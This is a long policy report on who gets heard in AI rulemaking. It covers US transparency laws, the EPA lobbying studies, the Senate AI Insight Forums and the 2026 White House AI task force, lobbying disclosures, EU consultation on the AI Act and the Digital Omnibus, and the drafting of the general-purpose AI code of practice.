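The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House, reviews significant rules before agencies publish them, usually once as a proposal and again in final form. President Clinton's 1993 executive order lets outsiders request a meeting with OIRA during the review. OIRA must publish the date, the rule discussed and the names of those who attended, and it posts any documents they hand over. It does not have to record what they said. OIRA's public log covers only OIRA, so it does not include a company's calls to other parts of the White House.

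Because the log is public, researchers can count the visitors. Wagner and colleagues cite a study by the legal scholar Steven Croley, who found that 56% of OIRA's meetings were only with industry and 10% only with public interest groups. They also cite a 2003 review by government auditors of rules that OIRA had significantly affected and for which comments were available. In about 70% of those rules, OIRA's intervention reinforced views that industry had expressed. In February 2025, President Trump extended OIRA review to independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. But the AI Action Plan and the June 2026 order on model testing were not agency rules, so they created no such log.

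Confidential submissions leave less of a public record. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential business information. In 2019 the Supreme Court made this easier by ruling that a company doesn't have to show that release would cause it substantial harm. The company has to show that it keeps the information private, and its case is stronger if the government promised to do the same. Another law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. If a journalist requests a document that may contain trade secrets, the agency normally notifies the company and lets it object before releasing anything.

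When a company makes a confidential submission on a proposed rule, the docket may include a redacted copy or a note that the agency has the document. If the company shares the information in another setting, such as a voluntary model test, outsiders may not know there is anything to request. Rules that require companies to disclose information to the government can also leave the public uninformed. For example, the Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 reporting rule for AI developers relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which restricts publication of information that companies submit in confidence. The public would therefore have learned much less than officials.

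The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 provides the fullest record of any of these routes. It covers groups that the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice, and requires them to have a charter and a fairly balanced membership. The government must announce their meetings in advance, normally let the public attend, and make the minutes and papers available. Officials can close a meeting for reasons such as secrecy.

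The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not cover groups made up only of federal officials. It also usually doesn't cover events where each guest gives a personal opinion and the group makes no joint recommendation. An agency can therefore invite twelve companies to a roundtable, tell them it isn't looking for consensus, and hear much the same advice a committee would have given, without having to keep minutes.

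### Counting the contacts: the EPA's air toxics rules

Private contact is hard to study if nobody has to write it down. But the EPA logged much of its early contact with outsiders while it was writing limits on toxic air pollution, although the law did not require it to. Wagner and colleagues used these logs to study 90 rules issued between 1994 and 2009, nearly all of the agency's standards for large industrial sources. Each rule covered one industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. The EPA has a reputation for resisting the usual forms of capture, such as gifts and the promise of jobs, so the researchers thought any imbalance would more likely come from the procedure than from friendly officials.

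Law students coded each contact in the logs by date, type and sender. They also read the EPA's published explanation of each final rule, which covers the significant comments and the agency's responses, and recorded whether each change weakened or strengthened the proposal. On average, the agency had 178 contacts with outside groups per rule before it proposed the rule.

| Measure | Industry | State regulators | Public interest groups |
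|---|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts per rule before the proposal | 84 | 9 | 0.7 |
| Comments per rule on the proposal | 35 (81% of the total) | about 5, in a sample of 35 rules | 2.4 (4% of the total) |
| Rules on which the group commented | all 90 | 72 | fewer than half (48%) |

Summaries of the study differ on how much more early contact industry had than public interest groups. In one passage the article puts industry's informal contacts at 170 or more times those of public interest groups, but its averages of 84 and 0.7 per rule give a ratio of 120. The larger figure may come from adding 84 to 86, industry's average number of written exchanges per rule that followed formal requests for data. Both ratios depend on a small number of public interest contacts, since 0.7 per rule is only about 63 across all 90 rules.

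The EPA started more than a third of the informal written contacts, so not all 84 contacts were lobbying visits. In an earlier study by Cary Coglianese, quoted by Wagner and colleagues, an EPA official said that without industry's help the agency would write ridiculous rules because it would not understand what it was regulating.

After the EPA published a proposal, commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and the agency changed the text in response to about 13 of them. Of those changes, 83% weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. The agency rejected about a third of requests to weaken a rule and more than half of requests to strengthen one. Rules that attracted more industry comments tended to have more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56.

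These figures describe the open comment stage. The researchers had no draft from before industry became involved to compare with the proposal, so they could not measure what the private contacts achieved. The 83% figure has weaknesses too. The EPA rarely named the commenter behind a change, so the researchers assumed that industry had wanted every weakening change and public interest groups every strengthening one. They could not tell small changes from large ones. The students also disagreed a lot about some categories. Their agreement score for changes in the public interest groups' favour was 0.36, far below the researchers' benchmark of 0.75. Finally, deleting a requirement is legally safer than adding one, because an unexpected addition can force the agency to restart the comment period. Some tilt towards weaker rules would therefore probably appear even if officials favoured nobody.

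Courts had set deadlines for 66 of the 90 rules, and the researchers expected, but had not yet confirmed, that public interest groups had brought most or all of the lawsuits behind those deadlines. After the rules were final, the two sides filed petitions and lawsuits in nearly equal numbers. Courts reached judgments on six rules, and environmental groups won in five of those cases. These wins are the study's best evidence that some rules were laxer than the law allowed, although six is a small number and groups tend to litigate where they expect to win.

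Wagner and colleagues blame the imbalance on technical detail and on information that only the regulated companies hold, and AI rules would share both features. But AI gets much more press than boat building. In the study, public interest groups sent an average of 9.7 comments for each of the twelve rules that major newspapers covered, compared with about 1.4 for each of the rest. Most of the coverage came after the comment period had closed, so the groups may have attracted the reporters rather than the reverse.

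### Evidence from participants and from meeting logs

Susan Webb Yackee, a political scientist, studied the same early stage in a 2012 article, *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*. Most agencies keep no logs like the EPA's, so she relied on participants' reports of off-the-record lobbying in federal rulemakings. Her results suggest that this lobbying influences both what agencies put into their proposals and what they leave out. A docket can rarely show the omissions, because commenters can't object to an idea that officials dropped before publication. Yackee's method covered conversations that nobody had logged, but it couldn't establish what people had said in them. Participants may also misjudge their own influence, especially paid lobbyists.

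Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, had unusually good official records for her 2013 article on the Volcker Rule, which Congress included in its 2010 reforms after the financial crisis to stop banks from trading for their own profit. The regulators who had to work out the details published logs of their meetings with outsiders before they had proposed anything. Their early call for comments also brought in about 8,000 letters, most of them copies of a form letter. Financial firms, their trade associations and their law firms accounted for about 93% of the logged meetings, though someone who read only the letters might have thought that ordinary people dominated the debate.

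The Volcker logs listed names, dates and often a topic, but seldom what the visitors asked for. Krawiec could use them to show who had access, but not what the visitors got in return or whether one meeting with a consumer group had mattered more than ten with banks. She could count the meetings only because the agencies had chosen to publish the logs. The law would have let them withhold the logs until the proposal came out, and perhaps afterwards.

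### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

Most of these rules don't apply to Congress. It is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and the advisory committee law, and senators don't have to log their meetings. The Senate could therefore choose any format when it wanted to learn about AI in 2023.

Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, organised nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023 with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Any senator could attend, but reporters could not. More than 150 people took part. The first forum, on 13 September, had 22 guests, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The guests also included the president of the AFL-CIO (the main US trade union federation), the civil rights lawyer Maya Wiley and Deborah Raji, a researcher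 who studies how to audit AI systems. Later forums covered subjects such as elections, jobs, copyright and national security.

The organisers published the guest lists and participants' written statements, but no transcript. In May 2024 the four senators issued a "roadmap" that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defence and left most questions of regulation to the Senate's committees.

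Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, who lead the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a group that campaigns for AI laws and public participation, objected to the closed meetings. They wanted Congress to work on AI policy in the open, where the public could hear what the companies told senators. Senator Elizabeth Warren also complained about the format, saying the Senate was asking for advice from companies it might regulate.

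Schumer defended the forums mainly as a faster and better way for senators to learn about AI. He argued that Congress could not learn enough from ordinary hearings, where each senator gets about five minutes to question witnesses. He wanted people who disagreed to argue with each other in front of senators, and thought they would do so more freely without cameras. The forums did not replace public hearings. A Senate subcommittee questioned Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in public the day before the first forum.

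The organisers published the prepared statements, which a docket could have supplied, but kept private the discussions that were their reason for closing the meetings. Outsiders can't check whether the arguments were any better than those in a hearing. The best-known account of the first forum came from Schumer, who told reporters that he had asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI and that everyone had raised a hand. Guests who wanted a strict licensing system and guests who wanted a federal law to block state rules could both have raised their hands.

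### The Clayton task force

In October 2026, days after the heads of AI companies came to Washington to sign their voluntary accord, the White House set up a task force on federal AI policy. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the president chose Clayton to lead it, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump announced that it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. That list is broader than the guest list at the signing, but the announcement gave no docket, deadline or address for submissions.

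The task force first met officially on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that it had adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period ending in mid-February 2027. The task force also asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. It promised to engage with the developers of frontier models throughout its work. According to Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026), Clayton told CNBC that the task force had also set up protocols and committees at the meeting.

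The advisory committee law normally applies to the president's science council, so the public should get notice of its meetings and see its papers, unless officials close a session. But the law exempts groups made up only of federal officials, and all the task force members the Associated Press named are federal officials. The task force also hasn't proposed a rule, so its members don't have to put anything in a docket when they talk to developers. Because the director of national intelligence leads it, the task force may also have more reason than most bodies to classify what it hears.

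A journalist could still file a freedom-of-information request for calendars and emails with Clayton's office or Ferguson's agency, but not with Wiles, because the law does not cover the president's closest staff. Unless the task force publishes a list of its meetings, it will be hard to establish whether it gave religious and consumer groups as much time as it gave the companies.

### What lobbying disclosures show and leave out

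Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, organisations that employ lobbyists must also report every quarter how much they spent, the subjects they lobbied on, the agencies and houses of Congress they contacted, and the lobbyists' names. Reports for July to September 2026 were due in October.

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in that quarter, more than any other Big Tech company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), published by the news arm of POGO, a watchdog group that investigates government, describes a spike in AI companies' spending while they faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation.

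The newer companies had already been spending much more on lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic spent a record $3.17 million between them in the second quarter, and Anthropic alone spent more than the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). In the first half of the year, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly what they had spent in earlier years. Meta spent slightly more in the third quarter alone than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in those six months.

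These totals cover everything a company lobbies about. Meta also lobbies on privacy, children's safety and taxes, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the $5.9 million went on AI. The reports list subjects but not positions. An AI company that lists antitrust, for instance, may want the government to act against a rival, or may want permission to cooperate with rivals on safety. The reports also omit which officials the lobbyists met and when, so an entry for the White House could mean an email to a junior aide or an hour with the president.

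Some contacts never appear in the reports. The law exempts responses to a public call for comments, testimony to Congress, and written answers to an official's request for specific information. In the executive branch, it covers contact with senior officials and political appointees but generally not with career staff, so a company could spend a week explaining its safety tests to government scientists without reporting it as lobbying. People who spend less than a fifth of their working time for an employer on lobbying don't have to register, which exempts most chief executives. The executives who went to the White House in September could have made detailed requests to the president without their names appearing in any report.

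Calder's chief executive met the official himself, so he would have had nothing to file. The model provider that opposed him probably employs lobbyists, so the journalist could at least find their names, a spending total and perhaps a mention of artificial intelligence in their filings.

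## How the European Union consults on AI law

If Calder also sold its assistant to clinics in Germany, it would have to keep track of the European Commission as well as US agencies. The Commission has, in principle, the exclusive right to propose EU laws, and the EU treaties require it to consult broadly with the parties concerned. The treaties leave the method to the Commission, which describes it in its Better Regulation rules, made up of guidelines and a longer "toolbox". The rules also cover when officials should carry out an impact assessment, a study of a proposal's likely effects and alternatives.

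The Better Regulation rules are not a law, but the Commission can't simply ignore them. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, investigates complaints about how EU institutions behave. In her *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), she repeated a principle from the EU courts that an institution limits its own discretion when it publishes internal rules.

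### From call for evidence to summary report

The Commission usually begins with a call for evidence, a few pages describing a problem and the options it is considering. It posts the call on its Have Your Say website, where people normally have four weeks to respond. For a major proposal it also runs a questionnaire, normally for twelve weeks. Most of the questions are multiple choice, but respondents can add comments or upload a position paper. Officials then publish a factual summary of the replies. Later they write a synopsis report, which covers all the consultation on the proposal and should explain how they used the input.

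Once the Commission has approved the proposal and sent it to Parliament and the Council, members of the public normally have eight weeks to respond again. The Commission summarises this feedback and passes it to the two institutions, which are by then deciding what to change.

The European Commission asks its main questions before it drafts a law, whereas a US agency takes comments on a draft rule. By the time the public can read the Commission's draft, the officials who wrote it no longer control it. Calder could point out a drafting mistake in its feedback to the Commission, but it would do better to tell a member of Parliament.

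The synopsis report can summarise hundreds of replies by theme. A respondent whose argument it leaves out can't sue on that ground, though a commenter on a US rule sometimes can. When someone challenges a law, EU judges look instead at what information lawmakers had. According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), a critique from a Berlin think tank, the Court of Justice has ruled that lawmakers must have enough information to judge whether a measure is proportionate, even without a formal impact assessment. Someone who thinks the Commission broke its own consultation rules can complain to the Ombudsman, whose recommendations are not binding.

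The comparison with a US agency is a little unfair to the Commission, because the AI Act is a statute and the US Congress has no duty to consult the public about statutes. When the Commission fills in the details of an existing law, it usually posts its draft for four weeks of comments. That is closer to US notice and comment, though officials still don't risk losing in court for leaving a comment unanswered.

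### Who responded on the AI Act

The Commission used its full consultation procedure for the AI Act. In February 2020 it published a White Paper, a discussion document, which suggested binding requirements for high-risk uses of AI. It also opened a questionnaire, which closed on 14 June. In the memorandum accompanying the later proposal, the Commission counted 1,215 contributions. Individuals sent 406, companies and business associations 352, and civil society 160 (129 from non-governmental organisations, 22 from trade unions and nine from consumer groups). Another 152 came from universities and research institutes, 73 from public authorities, and 72 from respondents who chose "other".

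Individuals made up a third of the respondents to the EU consultation, compared with 93% in the US docket on the AI Action Plan. Copyright was not yet the grievance it had become by 2025, and a long questionnaire about testing and liability probably put off people who wanted to send a short complaint. Businesses sent 29% of the contributions, a much larger share than in the US docket and more than twice that of civil society.

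The multiple-choice format makes positions easier to count than letters do, but it limits respondents to options that officials wrote. The Commission's summary reported that 42% of respondents wanted a new legal framework for AI, 33% thought existing laws might need changes, and 3% thought current law was fully sufficient. Asked whether new compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk uses, 43% agreed and 30% had doubts. The Commission took that approach in its April 2021 proposal, but it had already suggested it in the White Paper, so the answers can't show that respondents persuaded it.

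The feedback period on the proposal ran until 6 August 2021 and brought in 304 submissions. That was a quarter of the earlier number, although this was the first time anyone could comment on legal text. The Have Your Say website shows each submission, usually with the sender's name, type and country.

*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) used the Commission's consultations to compare what companies and other organisations outside government wanted. Every type of organisation expressed some concern about AI and supported regulation in some form. Businesses were less worried than the others and preferred looser rules, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. This is good evidence of the positions organisations were willing to put their names to, but little evidence of how strongly they held them or whether the Commission gave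 way to anyone.

Neither consultation covered the duties that now apply to model providers, because the 2021 proposal did not include them. Parliament and the Council added them during negotiations that ended in December 2023. Companies and campaign groups that wanted to influence those duties had to approach politicians and national ministries. The Commission consulted on them only afterwards, when it needed to explain, partly through the code of practice, how to comply.

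### What outsiders can learn about private contact

The EU has no equivalent of the D.C. Circuit's rulings on private contact during rulemaking. An outsider has to combine several sources to find out who has been talking to the Commission.

The Transparency Register is a public database of lobbyists run jointly by Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The law doesn't require organisations to join, but Commissioners and senior officials are not supposed to meet lobbyists who haven't. Each entry lists the organisation's aims, the EU files it follows, its lobbying staff and its estimated annual lobbying spending. If the model provider that supplies Calder has joined, the journalist can find out that it follows the AI Act, but not what it wants changed. As in the US reports, the spending figure covers every subject it lobbies on.

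The Commission fills some of the gap by publishing meetings. Two decisions of December 2024 require Commissioners and their cabinets (Decision 2024/3081) and staff in management posts (Decision 2024/3082) to publish their meetings with lobbyists, including the date, the organisations, the subject and minutes. This is more than the White House includes in its log of meetings on draft rules. But a Commission official writes the minutes and can keep them short. Staff below management rank, who often do the drafting, don't have to publish their meetings. The decisions also don't cover the national officials who negotiate in the Council, most of whom follow only their own countries' rules.

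The decisions also exempt meetings in which the Commission makes "direct and specific requests" for factual information, data or expertise. On its face, this is reasonable, because an official who calls an engineer to ask how long a test takes is doing research, and publishing every such call would discourage people from making them.

A journalist can request unpublished documents under a 2001 regulation. The institution has 15 working days to answer and can extend that once by another 15. It may withhold documents to protect commercial interests or, in some cases, a decision it has not yet taken. The European Ombudsman's *EO express 02/2026* (2026), a newsletter, describes two requests where the Ombudsman found maladministration in the Commission's handling. One was for a report by the social media platform X on its compliance with EU digital rules. The Commission refused to assess whether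 the report could be released, arguing that it could presume such reports confidential. The other was for a text message from the president of France to the Commission's president. Requests only work for documents that the institution has kept, and the Ombudsman asked the Commission to keep text messages between Commissioners and national leaders in future.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The amendment that delayed most of the AI Act's high-risk duties went through a much shorter procedure than the Act itself. It is part of a "simplification" programme in which the Commission aims to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all businesses and 35% for small and medium-sized ones by 2030. In 2025 the Commission proposed ten omnibus packages, each of which amends several laws at once. The main parts of the digital package were a proposal on data, privacy and cybersecurity and a separate Digital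 Omnibus on AI.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a slide presentation for national officials, lists the consultations behind the package: three public consultations (on AI, cybersecurity and data), a call for evidence, a panel of small and medium-sized firms, "implementation dialogues" and reality checks. In a reality check, the Commission meets company practitioners to ask how EU law works in practice.

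The three public consultations were mainly about plans other than the omnibus. The one on AI was about a strategy for getting more companies and public bodies to use the technology, although respondents could also use it to complain about the AI Act. The call for evidence was about the omnibus, but it described aims and included no draft articles. The Commission did not ask the public to comment on its draft of the delay in any of these steps.

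| Date | Step | What outsiders could respond to |
|---|---|---|
| April to July 2025 | Three public consultations | Questions about AI, cybersecurity and data plans |
| September 2025 | Five reality checks | Whatever officials raised with the people they invited |
| 16 September to 14 October 2025 | Call for evidence | A short outline of the aims |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission adopts the proposal | |
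| Until 20 January 2026 | Feedback on the proposal | The full text |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament agrees its position and starts talks with the Council | No formal consultation |
| May and June 2026 | Deal, then adoption | No formal consultation |

Because the technical standards were late, the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties should start only after it had confirmed that standards and other help were available. They would start six months after confirmation for uses such as hiring, and twelve months after for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. If the confirmation never came, the duties would start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Parliament and the Council adopted those two fixed dates.

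The Commission did no full impact assessment, arguing that the changes were targeted and technical and left no real alternatives to compare. The Jacques Delors Centre replied that the Commission could at least have examined the risk to individuals of delaying rules meant to protect their safety and rights. The Commission instead published a staff document that estimated savings for business. One proposal would no longer require companies to register a system in an EU database if they consider it exempt from the high-risk rules. The Commission put the saving at €100 per company and €148,500 a year in total, which implies fewer than 1,500 companies. It did not estimate what enforcement would cost without the register, or what the public would lose by not knowing who had claimed an exemption.

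The Commission had a stronger case for acting quickly than for skipping the analysis. The original duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and a delay adopted after that date would have been much less useful. But the Commission could have asked for views on a delay in the summer of 2025, when it was already consulting on AI.

It is harder to establish who attended the reality checks. *'Reality check' discussions for digital amendments arranged by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi and Tar, 2025) reported in early September that there would be five, on AI, cybersecurity, data, privacy and digital identity, and that they would bring together companies, civil society and trade groups. This description of the plan doesn't show how many participants would come from each group.

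On 16 October 2025, Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the Commission for the names of the people invited or attending and the organisations they represented. On 6 November, the day the answer was due, the Commission extended the deadline to 27 November, saying it had to consult several departments. Vranken objected that the regulation allows extensions only in exceptional cases, such as a request for a very long document, and that the omnibus was due on 19 November. Under the new deadline, he might not learn who had advised on the proposal until eight days after it came out. The Commission then sent a reply with four attachments, but the messages on the public page for his request name no attendees.

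Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl later compared the package with lobbying papers in *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026). Companies and trade bodies including Apple and DigitalEurope have rejected the Observatory's claims about their lobbying, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*.

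The AI part of the package is now law, but the part on data and privacy is still going through Parliament. The *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (WKO, 2026), from Austria's chamber of commerce, reports that two parliamentary committees had published a draft report backing simplification while insisting on keeping existing privacy standards. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026) point out in *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for Parliament, that the Commission is also reviewing the combined effect of all its digital laws. It took public comments until 11 March 2026 and plans to finish the review in early 2027. The findings could lead to another omnibus.

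Consultation on the technical standards, whose lateness justified the delay, is also a problem. The Commission has asked standards bodies outside the EU institutions to write them, and a company that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding duties in the Act. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness about how those bodies work.

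### Are reality checks consultation?

The Commission justifies reality checks by arguing that practitioners know where rules fail. In a 2025 policy paper on simplification, it named "practitioners in companies" as the people it most wanted to hear from. Calder's compliance officer might know that a form requires the result of a test that no laboratory yet offers. A trade association's lobbyist may never have seen the form, and a campaign group almost certainly hasn't.

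A compliance officer knows much more about what a rule costs her company than about what it achieves for other people. She can say what it costs to register a system, but she has no particular reason to know whether a patient or a journalist would ever look it up. If officials ask mostly companies, they will get good information about costs and little about benefits. The staff document on the omnibus has the same imbalance, though the reality checks may not have caused it.

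Campaign groups complain more broadly that business dominates the Commission's contacts and that reality checks make this worse. The *Open Letter Pro regulation Declaration* (2026), from the EEB, a federation of environmental groups, and its allies, states that 40% of meetings held by Commissioners' cabinets were with companies, 29% with business associations and 16% with non-governmental organisations. The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026) cites a count by Corporate Europe Observatory in which 84% of the meetings that 13 Commissioners held in 2025 were with business and 7.8% with civil society. Valdis Dombrovskis, the Commissioner for simplification, met business groups in 182 of his 184 meetings, and Stéphane Séjourné, the Commissioner for industry, did so in all 84 of his.

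The two counts cover different officials, which may explain much of the gap between 69% and 84%. A Commissioner for industry would also be expected to meet more companies than most of his colleagues. Even so, 182 out of 184 is hard to reconcile with a programme that also affects consumers and workers. Both counts probably omit the reality checks, because the Commission treats them as exempt from the publication rules.

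The Good Lobby's *The Commission's response to our demand* (2026) describes how the Commission answered more than 60 organisations that had complained about its plans for the Better Regulation rules. Michael Wimmer, a director in the Commission's central secretariat, wrote that "no single group can dominate policymaking" and that reality checks complement public consultation without replacing it. The Good Lobby, which had signed the complaint, disagreed, arguing that for the omnibus packages the Commission had replaced wide consultation with formats that favoured business. Each side is partly right about the AI omnibus, because the Commission ran an open call for evidence but not the twelve-week questionnaire it would normally hold on a major proposal.

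Anjinho had already criticised the Commission over three other fast-tracked proposals, on farming, migrant smuggling and companies' responsibility for their supply chains. She found that the Commission had skipped impact assessments and public consultations, citing urgency without defining it. It had given its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the supply-chain proposal. She ruled that the failings together amounted to maladministration.

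In response, the Commission promised in February 2026 to keep better records and to hold a call for evidence, a reality check or another targeted consultation even on urgent proposals. It also promised to publish a summary of stakeholders' input alongside these proposals, but left this out when it repeated its promises in April. Anjinho remained unconvinced when she closed the case on 23 June. She thought people should be able to comment on the Commission's preferred options once these were fully developed, and a call for evidence comes too early for that. She also found it unclear whether reality checks gave all sides balanced representation.

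Some campaigners have overstated that finding. *Ombudswoman keeps heat on Commission over fast-tracked rollback agenda* (2026), a press release from the environmental law group ClientEarth, one of the complainants, credits Anjinho with making clear that reality checks are structurally imbalanced in favour of big lobbies. The complainants had argued something close to that, but Anjinho said only that she could not tell whether it was true.

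On 2 July 2026 Anjinho opened inquiry 1029/2026/KR, after a complaint that the Commission had exempted reality checks from its standard transparency measures. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures that 'reality check' consultations meet transparency requirements* (Anjinho, 2026), sets out the Commission's justification that reality checks fall under the exemption for requests for factual information, data or expertise. She asked how the Commission keeps reality checks within that limit and stops them from turning into exchanges of views on policy, whether it has written criteria for this, and whether anyone checks.

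The limit is hard to keep to in a real conversation. Suppose an official asks Calder's compliance officer why the company isn't ready for the AI Act. She replies that the technical standards don't exist yet, which is a fact. If she adds that the deadline should therefore move by a year, she is lobbying, though any competent official would already have inferred the request from the fact. The AI omnibus makes much the same change to the deadline for the same reason.

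The Commission has also described reality checks in two ways that seem inconsistent. It calls them requests for expertise to justify leaving them out of its published meetings, but it presented them as a form of stakeholder consultation when it had to show that it would still consult people on urgent proposals. If a reality check can count as consultation, it is difficult to see why the public should not know who took part.

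Anjinho also asked how the Commission prevents business interests from dominating, citing the complaint that the reality checks on the digital package were one-sided, and whether participants declare conflicts of interest. She requested a list of all reality checks in 2025 and 2026, with links to the Commission's announcements, and the names and employers of participants where the Commission had not published them. The Commission had told her that its departments announce reality checks on their websites and include the findings in later reports. She asked how trade unions, academics and campaign groups could see what companies had said while there was still time to respond.

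The Commission's reply was due on 18 September 2026. By early December neither side seemed to have published one. The Commission may well have sent it, since Anjinho had said she would probably pass any reply to the complainant for comment but only that she might publish it. If she finds maladministration again, she can recommend that the Commission release the lists of participants, but she can't order it to.

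## The drafting of the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act requires every model provider to have a policy for obeying EU copyright law. Providers must also document their models, except for open-source models that are not among the most advanced. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the Act defines as risks that are specific to such models' capabilities and can cause widespread harm, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act leaves the practical detail to the voluntary code of practice.

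Torchio and Goodgeri (2025) note in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, that no EU law lays down how to write such a code. The Commission could therefore largely choose its own method. It opened the process to companies, campaign groups, authors' associations and academics, but gave model providers more direct access to the drafters than anyone else.

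### Drafters, officials and contractors

Thirteen outside experts, five chairs and eight vice-chairs, wrote the code in four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered assessing systemic risks, technical measures against them, and how companies should manage the work internally. The chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The AI Office, the Commission unit in charge of general-purpose AI, selected the experts for their expertise and independence, including the absence of financial interests, according to their opening statement in Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Office also gave them organisational support and legal advice.

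The AI Office hired a consortium of two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, CEPS, to help run the process. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation published by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl in April 2025, found that all three had ties to model providers. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and later gave it a partner award. Accenture, which works with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera in 2024. CEPS's corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

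These ties matter because, according to insiders who spoke to the two groups, the consortium collected questions for meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. The thirteen drafters had hundreds of submissions to consider and probably relied on those summaries. But the investigation gave no example of a comment that the contractors had left out or distorted. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they may be politically problematic. He wanted to know whether the consortium had declared them and whether the Commission had checked. The Commission, Intellera and CEPS did not answer the groups' questions before publication. Wavestone declined to say what work it had done, citing its customers' privacy.

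### Three drafts and a late final text

The AI Office opened the process on 30 July 2024 with a public consultation and a call for participants. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the first plenary, held online on 30 September, according to the European Commission's page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Other counts range from nearly 400 approved organisations to 1,400 participants, partly because some are of organisations rather than people.

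In each round, the experts published a draft, participants commented through an online survey and in working group meetings, and the chairs met model providers separately. The *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) asked participants for their opinion on every measure within two weeks of the draft's publication.

| Text | Published | Time for written comments | Written replies |
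|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation before drafting | 30 July 2024 | Until September | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 14 days | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 27 days, over Christmas | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 19 days | About 158 on the general form alone |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | None | |

Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that the third draft came out three weeks later than planned. Participants sent their last comments by 30 March. The AI Act had set a deadline of 2 May for the finished code, but the experts and the AI Office took until 10 July, 23 days before the duties on model providers began to apply. The Commission published no further draft in the last three months before the code was finished.

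### Who could talk to the drafters

Most participants saw the chairs only in large online meetings. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, participants submitted questions beforehand through Slido and voted for the ones they liked, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. The sources said participants could not unmute themselves or type comments during the meeting, only react with emojis, and sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before seeing the document under discussion. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

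Model providers attended the same plenaries and also met the chairs in workshops of their own. The first was on 23 October 2024, before the first draft, and the fourth round was in late March 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the invitation list included 15 US companies, nearly half the total, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The list also included European developers such as Mistral. Civil society groups, which had long asked for a workshop too, got one after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends free expression, said the organisers told the groups that only minor changes were still possible.

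The Commission had promised transparency about the provider workshops, and it posted a news item about the first. But in late March 2025 its page on the process linked to no minutes, and Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said the AI Office had not distributed any to other participants, despite a commitment to do so. In December 2025 a researcher, Mateus Carvalho, requested records of the drafting through AsktheEU, a website that publishes such requests. His correspondence with the Commission shows that it held five sets of workshop minutes, lists of participants and hundreds of comment forms. In February 2026 the Commission asked him to limit his request to 15 documents. He objected, and it later sent him 17 attachments across three messages. Even if these included all the minutes, they arrived months after the code was final.

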